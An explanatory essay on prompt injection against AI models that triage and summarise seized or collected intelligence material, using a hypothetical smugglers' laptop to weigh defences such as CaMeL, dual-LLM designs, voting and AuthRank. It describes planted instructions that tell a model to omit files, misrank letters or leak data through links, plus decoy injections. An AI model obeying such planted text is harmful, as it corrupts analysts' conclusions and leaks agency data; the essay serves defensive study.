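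The last row shows what could happen if the smugglers had practised against the detector. The analyst would do the same amount of work, would probably find nothing, and could easily mistake that for proof that the laptop is clean. Nasr and colleagues' results make such a low detection rate plausible for an attacker who can practise, but they don't show that the smugglers would achieve it.

### Why intelligence text is harder than office text

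The calculation assumes that every clean file is equally likely to cause a false alarm. In intelligence material, the files most likely to cause one may be the most valuable, because a genuine order from the buyer to a driver resembles an injection more closely than a washing machine manual does. Suppose 1,000 of the laptop's files contain real orders, and the detector wrongly flags 10 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest. False alarms would rise only from 500 to about 590, but 100 of them would be orders. Software that deleted every flagged file would remove those 100 orders from the investigation to stop four or five hostile files.

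An office can recover from such mistakes more easily, because a customer whose harmless email is blocked can telephone or write again. An analyst can't ask the smugglers' supplier to resend a blocked message, and won't look for it without knowing that it existed.

Office systems can also be stricter about what they accept. A company can reject any PDF with hidden text and ask for a clean copy, and it will rarely lose anything important. On a seized laptop, hidden text might be a list of bank accounts that the owner wanted to conceal from the police. Converting each page to an image and giving the model only the text extracted by OCR would keep out hidden instructions, but it would also keep out the list of accounts.

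A model may also follow commands that nobody meant for it, like the supplier's request for an answer in English. Hines and colleagues call this an accidental injection. In an office, this might happen with an occasional memo, but a thread of 60 emails about a smuggling operation could give the model many more chances to make this mistake, because a large share of the messages may tell somebody to do something.

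A planted instruction is evidence. It suggests somebody expected an AI system to read the laptop, and what the author told the model to leave out may be what they most wanted to hide. If the author told the model to ignore messages about the northern port, an investigator would want to read those messages first. A filter that deleted the instruction without keeping a copy would protect the summary, but the investigator would lose that lead.

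## Limiting what one hostile document can reach

Markers, training and detectors all fail some of the time, so some engineers assume that a document will eventually mislead the model, and they limit the damage in advance. David C recommends that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. This rule came out of a discussion on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

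The smugglers' supplier cannot search the agency's database, change an entry or send a message from the agency's network, so under the rule a model reading the supplier's email can't either. David C reasons that a planted instruction can do as much harm as its author could with direct access to the model's tools. Ordinary software can enforce the rule by withholding the tools, whether or not the model recognises an attack.

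Privilege also covers what a model may read. The supplier has never seen the laptop, so a strict reading of the rule would keep the laptop's files out of the context while the model reads the supplier's email. That would prevent much of an analyst's work, which is comparing sources. In practice, designers are stricter about what a model can change or send than about what it can read.

Even a system that seems only to read can send information out. If a file on the laptop contains a link to a website the smugglers control, and the model opens the link, they learn that somebody is reading the laptop. The request could also carry some of the agency's data. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, analyses a similar case where an email makes an assistant put its user's account number into a web address and open it. The remedy is a "fence", which removes the ability to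 open web pages as soon as the model reads outside text.

Dongol used a proof checker to show that such a fence prevents planted text from causing leaks, even if the model is otherwise free to obey it. The proof assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single tool call and that secret data do not affect when the model obeys. The fence must also be in place before the first outside text arrives, because planted text can take effect during any delay. With the fence in place, the model can't finish a task that requires the web after it has read the document. Dongol points out that the proof doesn't account for this loss, so a system that refused every request would count as perfectly secure.

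### How CaMeL keeps documents out of the plan

In April 2023, Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern, a way for a system to act on documents without letting them determine its actions. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but is never given outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. It puts its answers into named containers, which the privileged model can pass from one tool to another without reading their contents.

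Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich found a weakness in this pattern and designed CaMeL (2025) to fix it. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the weakness with their example, in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Text planted in the notes can't add a step to the plan, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The privileged model then sends the document to that address without having seen the address itself.

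An analyst might similarly ask a system to find the supplier's phone number in the buyer's latest email and look it up in the agency's phone records. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. The privileged model reads only the analyst's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the number and searches the records.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software without a language model, runs the program one step at a time.
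3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns a value in the form of a phone number.
4. The interpreter tags the number as coming from the email. Anything derived from the number gets the same tag.
5. Before the search, the interpreter checks the tag against a policy that people have written in advance. It then runs the search, refuses it or asks the analyst.

Text planted in the email can't make the system copy the case file to an outside address, because the program has no such step. A suitable policy also protects Bob's document by letting the assistant send it only to addresses the user already trusts.

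That policy works because the user can say in advance which addresses are trustworthy. But the supplier's number is valuable to the agency because nobody there knew it before, so the policy has to allow searches for unknown numbers taken from untrusted emails. If planted text makes the quarantined model return a baker's number, the system will search for the baker's calls even though every check worked as designed.

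CaMeL also limits what the system can do. People have to write and maintain the policies, and its developers, quoted by Willison, warn that users who must approve too many actions may tire and stop checking. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) adds that the plan cannot depend on what the tools return.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of steps works whatever the documents contain. Looking up the supplier's number is data-independent, but following a lead usually isn't. The analyst will want port records if a letter mentions a ship, but border records if it mentions a lorry. A program can handle both cases only if the privileged model included them before anything read the letter.

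### What may pass from a document to the rest of the system

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. Four suit collected material. Of the other two, one lets a model choose from a fixed list of actions without seeing their results, and the other mainly protects against a hostile user.

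The simplest of the four is plan-then-execute, in which the model commits to a list of actions before it reads anything. Planted text can't add an action to the list, but it can make the model misuse the ones already there. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an assistant may only find and move files, but a hostile file could still make it find sensitive documents and move them to a public drive.

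Later designs let a little more information through, because a planner with no information about the documents often can't do its job. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let the quarantined model pass on numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list, none of which can contain a new instruction. Their shopping assistant reduces each customer review to two scores, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. No attack succeeded in the three systems they built. In *Twin Agent* (2026), the model that reads outside text sends short hints to the model that acts. In tests, this greatly reduced successful attacks and preserved much of the original agent's usefulness, but it offers no formal guarantee.

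| Design | What reads the collected text | What it can pass on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-then-execute | The model, after fixing its plan | Any text, but only into planned steps | The plan can't follow new leads |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model for each document | A short, checked result | No comparison between documents during reading |
| Dual LLM | A quarantined model without tools | A container the planner can't open | The planner can't reason about the contents |
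| Code-then-execute, as in CaMeL | A quarantined model without tools | A tagged value that must satisfy a policy | Somebody has to write the policies |
| Jacob and colleagues | A quarantined model that cannot choose actions | Numbers, yes or no, fixed choices | Facts without a field are lost |
| *Twin Agent* | An exploring model | Short hints | No formal guarantee |

FIDES, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues describe, lets the planner open a container, but then treats everything in the planner's context as untrusted and restricts its later actions. FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo with these restrictions on, but when they were off, attacks succeeded against every design in the comparison, including FIDES. The protection therefore depended on refusing actions, because hiding the text from the planner wasn't enough.

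According to Kolluri and colleagues, defences of this kind have reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks an agent completes by up to 30 per cent. They consider the usual comparison unfair, because it allows the protected agent no human approvals but places no limit on what the unprotected one may do. Their own design asks for fewer approvals, partly by letting a user declare a whole document trustworthy. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. An agency could hardly do this with a letter from the smugglers, because even a genuine letter comes from people who may want to deceive it.

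### Safe actions and wrong conclusions

Dongol observes that planted text in the dual-LLM pattern can "only corrupt an answer". This is reassuring for someone whose assistant can send money or delete files, but an analyst uses the system to get answers. The system may take no harmful action and still report the wrong delivery date.

In the passage Willison quotes, CaMeL's developers offer strong guarantees against unintended actions and data theft, but they don't promise accurate answers. *Capability-Based Data Flow Enforcement Against Prompt Injection*, a blog account of CaMeL, reports that they explicitly exclude text-to-text attacks, which change what a model writes without changing what the system does. An example would be a hostile file that changes Tuesday to Friday in a summary.

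The blog is a second-hand source, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, three of whom also worked on CaMeL, say much the same about the pattern CaMeL follows. In their example, a user asks an assistant to email the day's schedule to a manager. Text planted in the calendar can't change who receives the email, but it can change the schedule in it.

Other designs have the same limit. Jacob and colleagues exclude false or misleading inputs from the attacks they try to stop, because such inputs leave the model's task unchanged. Their restrictions on data would do little against these inputs, since a field that accepts only dates would still accept a wrong one, such as 21 June instead of 12 June. Dongol's proofs cover only leaks, not attacks that make a system misbehave without revealing anything.

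In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) point out that CaMeL does not inspect the agent's final output. They propose checking it for suspicious links, attempts to override instructions, and contradictions with the task. This might catch a summary that repeated a planted order to forward a file, but it would probably miss a false delivery date, which contains nothing suspicious.

Labelling data as trusted or untrusted doesn't solve the problem either. All the evidence in the smuggling case comes from collected material, so every finding would have the same "untrusted" label whether it was right or wrong. Labels that name the source would be more useful. CaMeL's tags can already record where a value came from, and an agency could keep them to show the source of each statement in a report. For a system that only writes summaries, this might matter more than CaMeL's ability to block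 actions.

Provenance doesn't reveal omissions, though, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recognise when discussing a product recommendation system. Quotations from reviews can support the stated advantages of one toaster without revealing that planted text made the system leave out another.

### Reading each document separately

Map-reduce gives conclusions some protection, because a separate copy of the model reads each document and another program combines the results. Text planted in one document can then affect only that document's result. With map-reduce, the note on the seized drive in the forensic experiment with the rhinoceroses could not have made the model misdescribe two photographs.

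*AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, RobustRAG, that generates an answer from each retrieved document separately and then combines the answers. The combining step also needs protection, because if a language model combines free-text answers, an instruction from a hostile document could survive in one of them and influence the final answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore recommend either combining the results without a language model or restricting what the combining model receives.

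Suppose the system retrieves ten documents about the next delivery. Seven are honest and give the date as 12 June, while three are hostile and give it as 19 June. A program counts the dates, and 12 June wins by seven votes to three. This result holds even if the model obeys every instruction in the hostile documents, because they control only three votes. More generally, hostile documents can't win as long as they are outnumbered by honest ones that give the right answer and that the model reads correctly.

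This protection weakens quickly when some honest documents omit the date. If only four of the seven include it, 12 June wins by just four votes to three. Suppose the model finds the date in an honest document 90 per cent of the time and otherwise reports no date, with independent errors. Then 12 June wins 99.7 per cent of the time if all seven include the date, but only 66 per cent of the time (0.9^4) if four do, because the model has to read all four correctly.

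Nobody can guarantee that only three of the retrieved documents will be hostile. The smugglers could copy a false letter 20 times, so the program should count independent authors instead of files. Independent authors are hard to count on a laptop full of unsigned notes and forwarded messages.

Reading documents separately also removes context. A message that says "same place as last time" is useless without the earlier message. To keep that context, the system could read a whole email thread together and give the thread one vote. A hostile message could then corrupt the model's report on that thread, but not the votes of other sources.

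Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that a hostile document can still influence its own result. A job applicant might use planted text to get a higher score, but could also get one by submitting an impressive CV. That argument doesn't work for someone who wants a low score. The smugglers' letter has to give the driver the correct delivery date, so the smugglers can't remove its valuable content without defeating its purpose. Planted text could make the triage model judge the letter worthless while leaving it useful to the driver, and reading each document separately would not prevent this.

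### Rewarding sources that others support

A simple vote gives every document the same weight. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, instead try to identify reliable sources by comparing what they say on many points. Their method works in four steps:

1. The system divides the documents into two groups and writes a draft summary of each group.
2. It breaks each draft into separate claims. These become the test for the documents in the other group, so no document can influence the claims that decide its own score.
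3. A model records whether each document supports, contradicts or doesn't mention each claim, and the system scores the documents on how well they agree.
4. The system removes documents with low scores and writes the final summary from the rest.

The scoring rule is meant to reward agreement that carries information. For each pair of documents, it measures how often they take the same position on the same claim, then subtracts how often their positions match on different claims. Two documents that contradict every claim always agree, but their positions match just as often on different claims as on the same one, so their agreement earns a score of zero.

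Jiang and colleagues tested this on two sets of questions. Each question came with four reliable documents, one that was correct but short, one that was plausible but false, and one that contained a prompt injection. The table shows how often the summary gave the right answer.

| Method | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Summary of claims with majority support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
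| Jiang and colleagues' method | 72.3% | 77.1% |

In another test, they added four documents that contradicted every claim. A score based on simple majority support then ranked the hostile document above the truthful ones, but their method scored the four new documents close to zero.

The gains are large, but the main test favors a method that relies on agreement, because five of the seven documents were correct. The documents were also synthetic, written by a model from reference answers. The four colluding documents used a crude strategy, and a group that told the same detailed false story would be harder to detect. The mathematical guarantees assume that the other sources are informative on average, which may not be true of files on a laptop whose owner expected it to be captured.

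The guarantees also concern sources that misreport a substantial share of claims. But a document could be accurate on 49 minor matters and false only on the delivery date. Its score would barely drop, and the system would accept the false date into the summary. Double agents have long done the same, passing on true information so that their handlers will believe an important lie.

Jiang and colleagues also hope to change how authors behave. If inaccurate pages disappear from summaries, a website that wants readers has a reason to be accurate. The smugglers, however, would want the agency's system to remove their genuine letter. An agency could use the method as a filter, but shouldn't expect it to make targets more honest.

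### AuthRank and the credibility of a source

AuthRank scores the credibility of documents before anyone asks a question. Jia and colleagues designed it for cyber threat intelligence (reports about hackers and their methods), where false reports can closely imitate genuine ones. They adapted it from PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages by the links that point to them.

Intelligence reports often lack explicit links, so Jia and colleagues used a language model to infer them. The model compares pairs of documents on similar subjects and scores how far the newer one continues or supports the older one, from 0 to 1. That score becomes the weight of a link from the newer document to the older one. If a collection has n documents, the basic authority of document d is

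A(d) = 0.15/n + 0.85 × Σ s(j, d) × A(j)

The sum covers every document j that links to d, and s(j, d) is the share of j's total link weight that goes to d. A document therefore gains authority when more documents support it, and gains more when those documents have authority. AuthRank then reduces the scores of old documents, adds credit for authors whose earlier documents scored well, and rescales the results to between 0 and 1.

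To answer a question, the system first finds the passages most similar to the question, taking twice as many as it needs. It keeps the half with the highest AuthRank scores and gives them to the model, along with their scores and an instruction to consider the scores. Because the system screens for similarity first, a famous but irrelevant document cannot displace a useful one.

Jia and colleagues first tested AuthRank on MS MARCO, a standard set of questions and documents, adding one to five false documents for each question. AuthRank improved accuracy by about 10 to 15 per cent in most cases. The documents had no dates or named authors, so this test didn't measure the adjustments for age and author.

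They then built a collection of about 300 excerpts on hacking groups and asked five questions, each with ten false passages designed to mislead the model. The model answered four correctly. For one of these four, whether the group Cozy Bear was Russian or Chinese, the system retrieved only one genuine article. A majority vote would have failed, but the genuine article scored 0.92 and the highest-scoring false passage only 0.31. For the fifth question, the system retrieved only false passages, all with low scores, and the model declined to answer.

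Declining was the right response, but five questions are far too few to estimate how often AuthRank would work, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. They don't report how the model answered those questions without AuthRank. Its training data may have included the fact that Cozy Bear is Russian. The correct answers were also widely published, so it was easy to find other documents that supported them, whereas agencies collect secret material largely to learn things that nobody has published.

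The attacker in the tests also tries to get false passages retrieved but doesn't know about the credibility score. Jia and colleagues warn that an attacker who did know could impersonate a respected author or create documents that support each other. Even without this, the model sometimes linked genuine documents to false ones because the false ones also contained true statements. Since adaptive attacks have defeated so many other defences, these results are little evidence of how AuthRank would perform against an opponent who has studied it. The smugglers would also have an advantage on their own laptop, where they control the contents and recorded dates of the files.

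### When one source alone holds the fact

Methods based on agreement work worst when only one document contains the answer, which is common in intelligence work. Suppose one genuine letter gives the date of the next delivery, and the other nine documents the system retrieves don't mention it. If the system requires support from at least two documents, it will discard the date. If it accepts the only date it finds, it will also accept a false date from a planted letter when no other document mentions one.

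The method that Jiang and colleagues propose can exclude the letter even if everything in it is true. Under their assumptions, and if all the other documents are alike, a document's expected score is

2p(1 − p) × c₁c₂ × r₁r₂

Here p is the share of claims that are true, c₁ is the share of claims on which the document takes a position, and r₁ is its reliability, from 0 for uninformative to 1 for always right. c₂ and r₂ are the same measures for the other documents. Suppose half the claims are true and c₂ and r₂ are both 0.8. A perfectly reliable letter that addresses one of 20 claims would have an expected score of 0.016, well below the threshold of 0.06 used in the experiments. If it addressed four of the 20, it would score 0.064 and just pass. The system would therefore tend to exclude a short note containing only the delivery date and place.

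AuthRank has a similar problem with new information. Documents can only link to earlier ones, so nothing links to the most recent message, and it gets the minimum basic authority of 0.15/n. Credit for an established author can raise its final score, but not if it comes from an unknown supplier. The message about the next delivery is likely to be among the newest on the laptop.

Jia and colleagues recognise this drawback. In another of their examples, an attacker publishes a blog post describing a web address as harmless, then uses the address in an attack. Without AuthRank, the model's answer repeated the post's claim. With AuthRank, its answer was that the address's status was unknown, because no reliable source mentioned it. That answer was better, but AuthRank could also suppress a genuine first warning from an unknown author. The researchers did not measure how often it suppresses genuine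 new reports.

Better scoring can't fully solve this problem, because a system that measures only agreement and reputation can give a true letter and a false one the same score. To tell them apart, the agency needs other evidence, such as whether the writer could have known the date, and a person will usually have to judge that.

Instead of choosing one date, the combining program can list every date it finds, with the number of independent sources and a link to each document. If three hostile documents give the date as 19 June and one genuine letter gives it as 12 June, both dates appear on the list. The hostile documents can't remove the true date once the system has retrieved the letter. Text planted in the letter itself could still make the model report that the letter contains no date.

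## What analysts and agencies would have to do differently

When a system lists both 12 June and 19 June as possible delivery dates, the analyst still has to decide which one to believe and whether the list is missing anything. Dekens advises open-source investigators to start by treating everything they collect as untrusted, including leaked PDFs and helpful spreadsheets of names. Dekens also adds the question "What does this source want my AI to do?" to the usual ones about a source's origin and motives.

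Ordinary source criticism omits that question, and analysts can ask it only about text they have seen. The article therefore includes an exercise with a web page, a PDF and a spreadsheet, each containing text that resembles an instruction. Readers have to preserve the files, find the instruction-like text and show how it affects an AI-assisted investigation.

Researchers have done little to turn such advice into a procedure. Palmieri and colleagues reviewed 74 studies and found none that proposed a complete verification pipeline, which would compare claims across sources, track provenance and detect hostile content. The workflow below combines measures that people have proposed or tested separately, and how well they work together is unknown.

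### The laptop in a defended workflow

Suppose the agency has just received the smugglers' laptop and wants a model to rank its 50,000 files and summarise the important ones. The table sets out six steps. The times are invented and assume an analyst can read 200 files in an eight-hour day.

| Step | Catches | Misses | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the original | Changes after seizure, such as text that a filter removed | Anything planted before seizure | Almost none |
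| Compare displayed with extracted text | Hidden text | Instructions in plain view, false evidence, volume | 17 hours for 1,000 files with differences |
| Keep provenance on every extracted fact | Invented entries, copies that look like separate sources | False evidence, omissions | 30 minutes for 30 entries |
| Sample files the model ranked low | Large-scale manipulation of the ranking | A single sunk file, in most cases | 12 hours for 300 files |
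| Open the original before relying on it | Wrong dates, invented certainty, bad translation | False evidence, files nobody opened | 2 hours for 20 documents |
| Log inputs and outputs | The cause and reach of an error, once someone finds it | Errors nobody notices | Almost none, then days after an incident |

**Preserving the original.** Technicians copy the drive and store the original, as the centre in Qatar did in 2005. They record a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Every later check depends on this step, although it doesn't itself expose manipulation by the smugglers. The agency has to save posts from the public channel as it collects them, because the group can edit or delete them within the hour. None of the studies that Palmieri and colleagues reviewed kept such copies. A good copy includes a picture of the page, which shows what a person would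 have seen, and the page's code, which shows what a model may have read.

Five of the six instructions on Saxton's fake council page told an assistant to take actions such as running a command or emailing files, which limits on its tools could stop. The sixth only told it to say that the service was free. To catch that kind of instruction, an analyst may need to compare the page as displayed with the text the model received. Courts face the same problem. Techdirt's *prompt injection* quotes a 2025 warning by Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana judge, that invisible instructions in a legal brief could bias a summary or influence a triage system.

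The agency could save most of the 17 hours by comparing only the files that a report cites. It would then miss hidden text that had pushed a letter down the ranking, because analysts would not have read that letter and so would not have cited it.

**Keeping provenance.** American intelligence analysts already work under a sourcing rule, Intelligence Community Directive 206. Pangea Research's *Show Your Work* explains that under this rule, readers must be able to find and retrieve the original sources. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published in May 2026 with agencies from the other Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand), similarly recommends that AI agents show where the key parts of their answers came from.

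The model should not write source references unaided. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question posed by a US Air Force intelligence staff, warns that a model may invent its sources. Ordinary software can record which file each passage came from and check that any words the model quotes appear in that file.

If an analyst reads a random 300 of the 49,500 low-ranked files and finds nothing useful, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the low-ranked files are useful (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). But 1 per cent would be 495 files, so the sample could still miss the one letter the case depends on.

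A keyword search would also help. The analyst can use it to find low-ranked files that mention the port, the buyer or a known ship, and read those first. Simple search software cannot follow instructions, so planted text cannot make it skip a letter. The search will still miss a letter that uses code words or is badly transcribed.

The analyst needs to open the original and see the displayed page and the extracted text side by side, along with the messages before and after. If the analyst cannot read the language, a linguist has to check the passage. This check exposes a summary that changed a letter's "will probably dock" to "will dock", but if the letter gives a false date, the check confirms only that the date is in the letter.

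Schlichtkrull (2025) calls this kind of manipulation an "attack by content" and recommends comparing claims with outside evidence. Checking the letter against port schedules or intercepted calls could take days that the table doesn't include, and there may be no evidence to find.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors also recommend checking critical points against several sources. They suggest that agents could validate each other's outputs too. This should catch some random mistakes, but it is a weaker check on planted text if the agents are copies of one model.

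**Logging.** David C recommends recording enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including everything a model reads and writes. Attackers usually have to refine their attacks, so failed attempts to use a tool can reveal an attack early. The smugglers would refine theirs on their own model, where the agency cannot see it. The agency might still notice the wording changing on their public channel if it saves every version of a post.

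Logs are more useful after someone has found an error, because the agency can then see which files the model had read, run it again without the suspect file, and trace every report that used the answer. The Five Eyes agencies advise against giving AI agents write access to logs, and warn that the logs can be very long and repetitive. If an agency used a model to search them, that model would also read the planted text.

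The analyst time in the table totals about 32 hours, or four working days, compared with a year to read the whole laptop. That is still a lot to add to a summary that takes minutes. If the delivery might be tomorrow, the analyst should probably start with the keyword list and the originals behind the summary, and leave the random sample for later.

### What an injection shows about its author

A planted instruction suggests that its author expected a model to read the laptop, and it can also show how far the group had prepared. A group that expected capture may keep its real accounts elsewhere. An instruction about translating or ranking files suggests that its author knows, or has guessed, how the agency works.

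How much analysts can learn from an injection depends on its wording and location. A laptop's owner may have saved an ordinary web page without noticing that it contained an injection like those Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes. The page's author may never have thought about intelligence agencies. An injection could also be a note that a buyer wrote for a supplier's AI assistant.

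Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the smugglers prepared the laptop for capture. A saved web page with an instruction to AI systems not to copy it is about as likely on an unprepared laptop as on a prepared one, so finding it leaves the chance at 10 per cent. A file in the buyer's own folder with an instruction to a model to leave out the northern port might be 100 times as likely on a prepared laptop as on an unprepared one. Finding that file would raise the chance to about 92 per cent.

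Identical hostile text on two seized laptops is weak evidence that their owners know each other, because people copy this kind of text from strangers. At least four malware authors copied the FRUITSHELL note this way.

Finding one injection is also a good reason to search the author's other files for more. Techdirt reports that a litigant hid more injections after earlier ones were discovered. The smugglers can't add any after the seizure, but they may have planted several before it.

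### An injection that the author wants found

If the agency discards every file that contains an injection, the smugglers can add an obvious one to a genuine delivery letter. The driver ignores the odd line at the bottom, and the agency throws away the correct date. This works even if the model resists every instruction, because it relies on the analyst's reaction.

Someone could also plant an injection in other people's documents to discredit those documents. The introduction to a reprint of an article by Dekens on evidence poisoning describes how people plant information, often years before an incident, to make a later argument plausible. A government that wanted to dismiss a set of leaked papers could point to an injection in them as proof of tampering.

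The smugglers could also use an injection as a decoy, telling the model to ignore whatever they want an investigator to look at first. Neither trick appears in the publicly known cases, but both would take little effort. An injection is therefore a lead about its author, and the analyst still has to judge the rest of the letter separately.

Intelligence officers already have a system for grading a source separately from the information it provides. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) describes this system, the Admiralty scale. It grades sources from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable) and information from 1 (most credible) to 5 (least credible). If the officer cannot judge, the source gets an F or the information gets a 6.

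A letter from an unknown writer starts with a reliability grade of F, which is not worse than an E. It means only that the agency has no record of how reliable the writer has been. The writer of a letter containing an injection may have been trying to mislead the agency's model while giving the driver accurate information. A single reliability grade cannot express both, so an injection is not a clear reason to change the F to an E. The delivery date should still get a good credibility number if an intercepted call confirms it.

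Research going back to the 1960s suggests that officers see the grades for source and information as closely related, even though the rules tell them to judge each separately. A poor grade for the source could therefore lower the grade of true information, which is what someone who plants a visible injection would hope for.

According to *reliable and verifiable osint with new standard*, by the software vendor Babel Street, the US citation standard for open-source intelligence requires every source to have a "source descriptor", a short description of what affects its quality or credibility. A similar note would help with the seized letter. An analyst could record that the letter contains hidden text addressed to an AI system and that an intercepted call supports the date.

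The analytic model should not get its own source grade. If the database listed the model as a usually reliable source, grade B, the unknown writer's letter could have an F while the model's summary of it had a B.

### Whether to use models on hostile text at all

The Five Eyes agencies recommend using agentic AI only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never giving it broad access to sensitive data. They want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency until standards and testing methods mature. Taken literally, their advice rules out an agent that searches an intelligence agency's secret files.

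The guidance covers systems that make plans and take actions, not models that only write summaries, although the agencies' warnings about the mistakes language models make apply to those too. Of the six organisations that wrote it, all except the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency are signals intelligence agencies or parts of them. But they wrote it for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry, so it does not show what they allow in their own intelligence work.

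The NCSC's warning about using language models in systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk also applies to summaries. On this view, a model can be used for a rough translation that a linguist will check, but not in software that permanently deletes every file the model ranks low. If planted text made the model rank a letter low, nobody could recover it.

The case for using models starts from the amount of material that nobody reads. The Air Force staff who posed Air University's research question called the ability to summarise everything the intelligence agencies know on a subject "too powerful a tool to ignore", though they added that nobody would trust a human analyst who made up sources. *The significance of AI and ML in OSINT to human investigators* (Dekens, 2026) gives the example of 800 PDFs with at least 300 pages each, which is at least 240,000 pages. The article appeared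 on the website of Dekens's employer, which has a commercial motive for publishing it, but the arithmetic is sound and Dekens also wrote the warning about sources that attack an investigator's AI.

Suppose the next delivery is in ten working days. An analyst without a model can read 2,000 of the laptop's 50,000 files by then, so if the files are in random order, the chance of reaching the one letter with the date is 4 per cent. Suppose a model would normally have an 80 per cent chance of ranking that letter in the top 500, but the smugglers' planted text pushes it out of the top 500 half the time. An analyst who reads those 500 files then has a 40 per cent chance of finding the letter, which is still ten times the chance from reading at random.

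No competent agency would read at random, however. If a keyword search finds the letter 30 per cent of the time, the model's advantage is only ten percentage points, and the analyst could use both. The calculation also leaves out wrong answers. An analyst who has not found the letter knows that the date is missing, whereas an agency that trusts a manipulated summary could send a team to the wrong port.

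Supporters of adoption can also point out that people are easy to deceive. Palmieri and colleagues describe an experiment by Ranade and colleagues in which ten professional threat hunters, who look for signs of hackers, judged machine-written fake reports to be true as often as genuine ones. Palmieri and colleagues also describe a study in which about 9 per cent of 1.96 million tweets from professional open-source communities contained misinformation. Ten threat hunters are a very small sample, but their result is a reason not to assume that a human reader would have caught a forged letter.

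The argument supports models less than it first seems to. Both studies concern false evidence, and neither shows that people obey commands in the documents they read. If experts cannot recognise a fake report, they are also a weak safeguard when a model passes one on. An agency that relies on analysts to check a model's work needs evidence that they can.

Adopting a system too early can also delay its use later. Paul Scharre, writing for the Washington research institute CNAS, wants the US military to adopt AI faster. But he recalls that the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, both times under human supervision. After the second incident, the military effectively took the Patriot out of use for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. An agency could similarly lose the use of a model if its analysts stopped trusting it after planted text manipulated one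 summary.

Palmieri and colleagues propose a compromise in which models help with collection and triage while analysts remain responsible for verification, reporting and supporting decisions. This is sensible for summaries, where an analyst can compare each statement with its source, but less convincing for triage, because an analyst cannot verify a file that never reaches them. A safer version would let the model add files to an analyst's reading list but never remove one that a keyword search or a colleague had put there. The smugglers could still waste the analyst's time by getting the model to add irrelevant files.

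### What a useful test would measure

Much of this dispute depends on figures that an agency could obtain itself. In *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, Riehle (2025) identifies three ways intelligence organisations have judged analysis: whether it met professional standards, was accurate, or made a difference to a decision-maker. Riehle considers none of them perfect. Professional standards alone would be a poor test here, because a summary could be objective and cite all its sources but still omit the delivery date.

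A closed case makes accuracy easier to measure, because the agency already knows who the supplier was and when the parts arrived. Testers would make two copies of the seized drive and add instructions, false evidence and large numbers of decoys to one of them. They should know how the defences work and write in the languages of the documents the agency collects. Separate groups of analysts would then investigate each copy, some with the model and others with keyword search alone. The table shows invented results for the share of analysts who name the right supplier and date.

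| Method | Clean copy | Hostile copy |
|---|---|---|
| With the model | 80% | 60% |
| Keyword search alone | 45% | 40% |

In this example, the model's users lose 20 percentage points because of the planted material and the others lose only five, but the model's users still do better on the hostile copy. The attack success rate for planted instructions would not show either result.

The agency would need nearly 100 analysts in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 60 and 40 per cent at the usual level of statistical significance. Few agencies could spare that many, but each analyst could work on several closed cases. Two of the human studies that Palmieri and colleagues reviewed had only ten participants each.

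The agency should also record how long the analysts took, whether they noticed the manipulation, and how often they stated a false claim as fact instead of attributing it to a document. Graders tend to disagree about the quality of intelligence reports, so at least three people should grade each one. The agency could then ask officials what they would do after reading a report, such as which port they would send a team to and on what day. Palmieri and colleagues found no study that measured whether AI-assisted intelligence led to better decisions.

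In *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information*, Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) had 74 intelligence analysts and 175 other people rate information whose source reliability and credibility varied. An agency could run a separate experiment on visible injections by giving half its analysts a true letter with an obvious injection and the other half the same letter without it. If the first group rejected the correct date more often, the smugglers could discredit their own genuine letters by adding obvious injections.

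One good result would not be enough to show that the system resists planted text. The Five Eyes agencies caution that current tests of agents can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, and that agents may behave differently when evaluated. The agency would therefore have to vary the planted text, make the test resemble ordinary work and repeat it whenever it changed the model. It should run the test on a separate copy of the system to keep the false delivery dates out of its real database.
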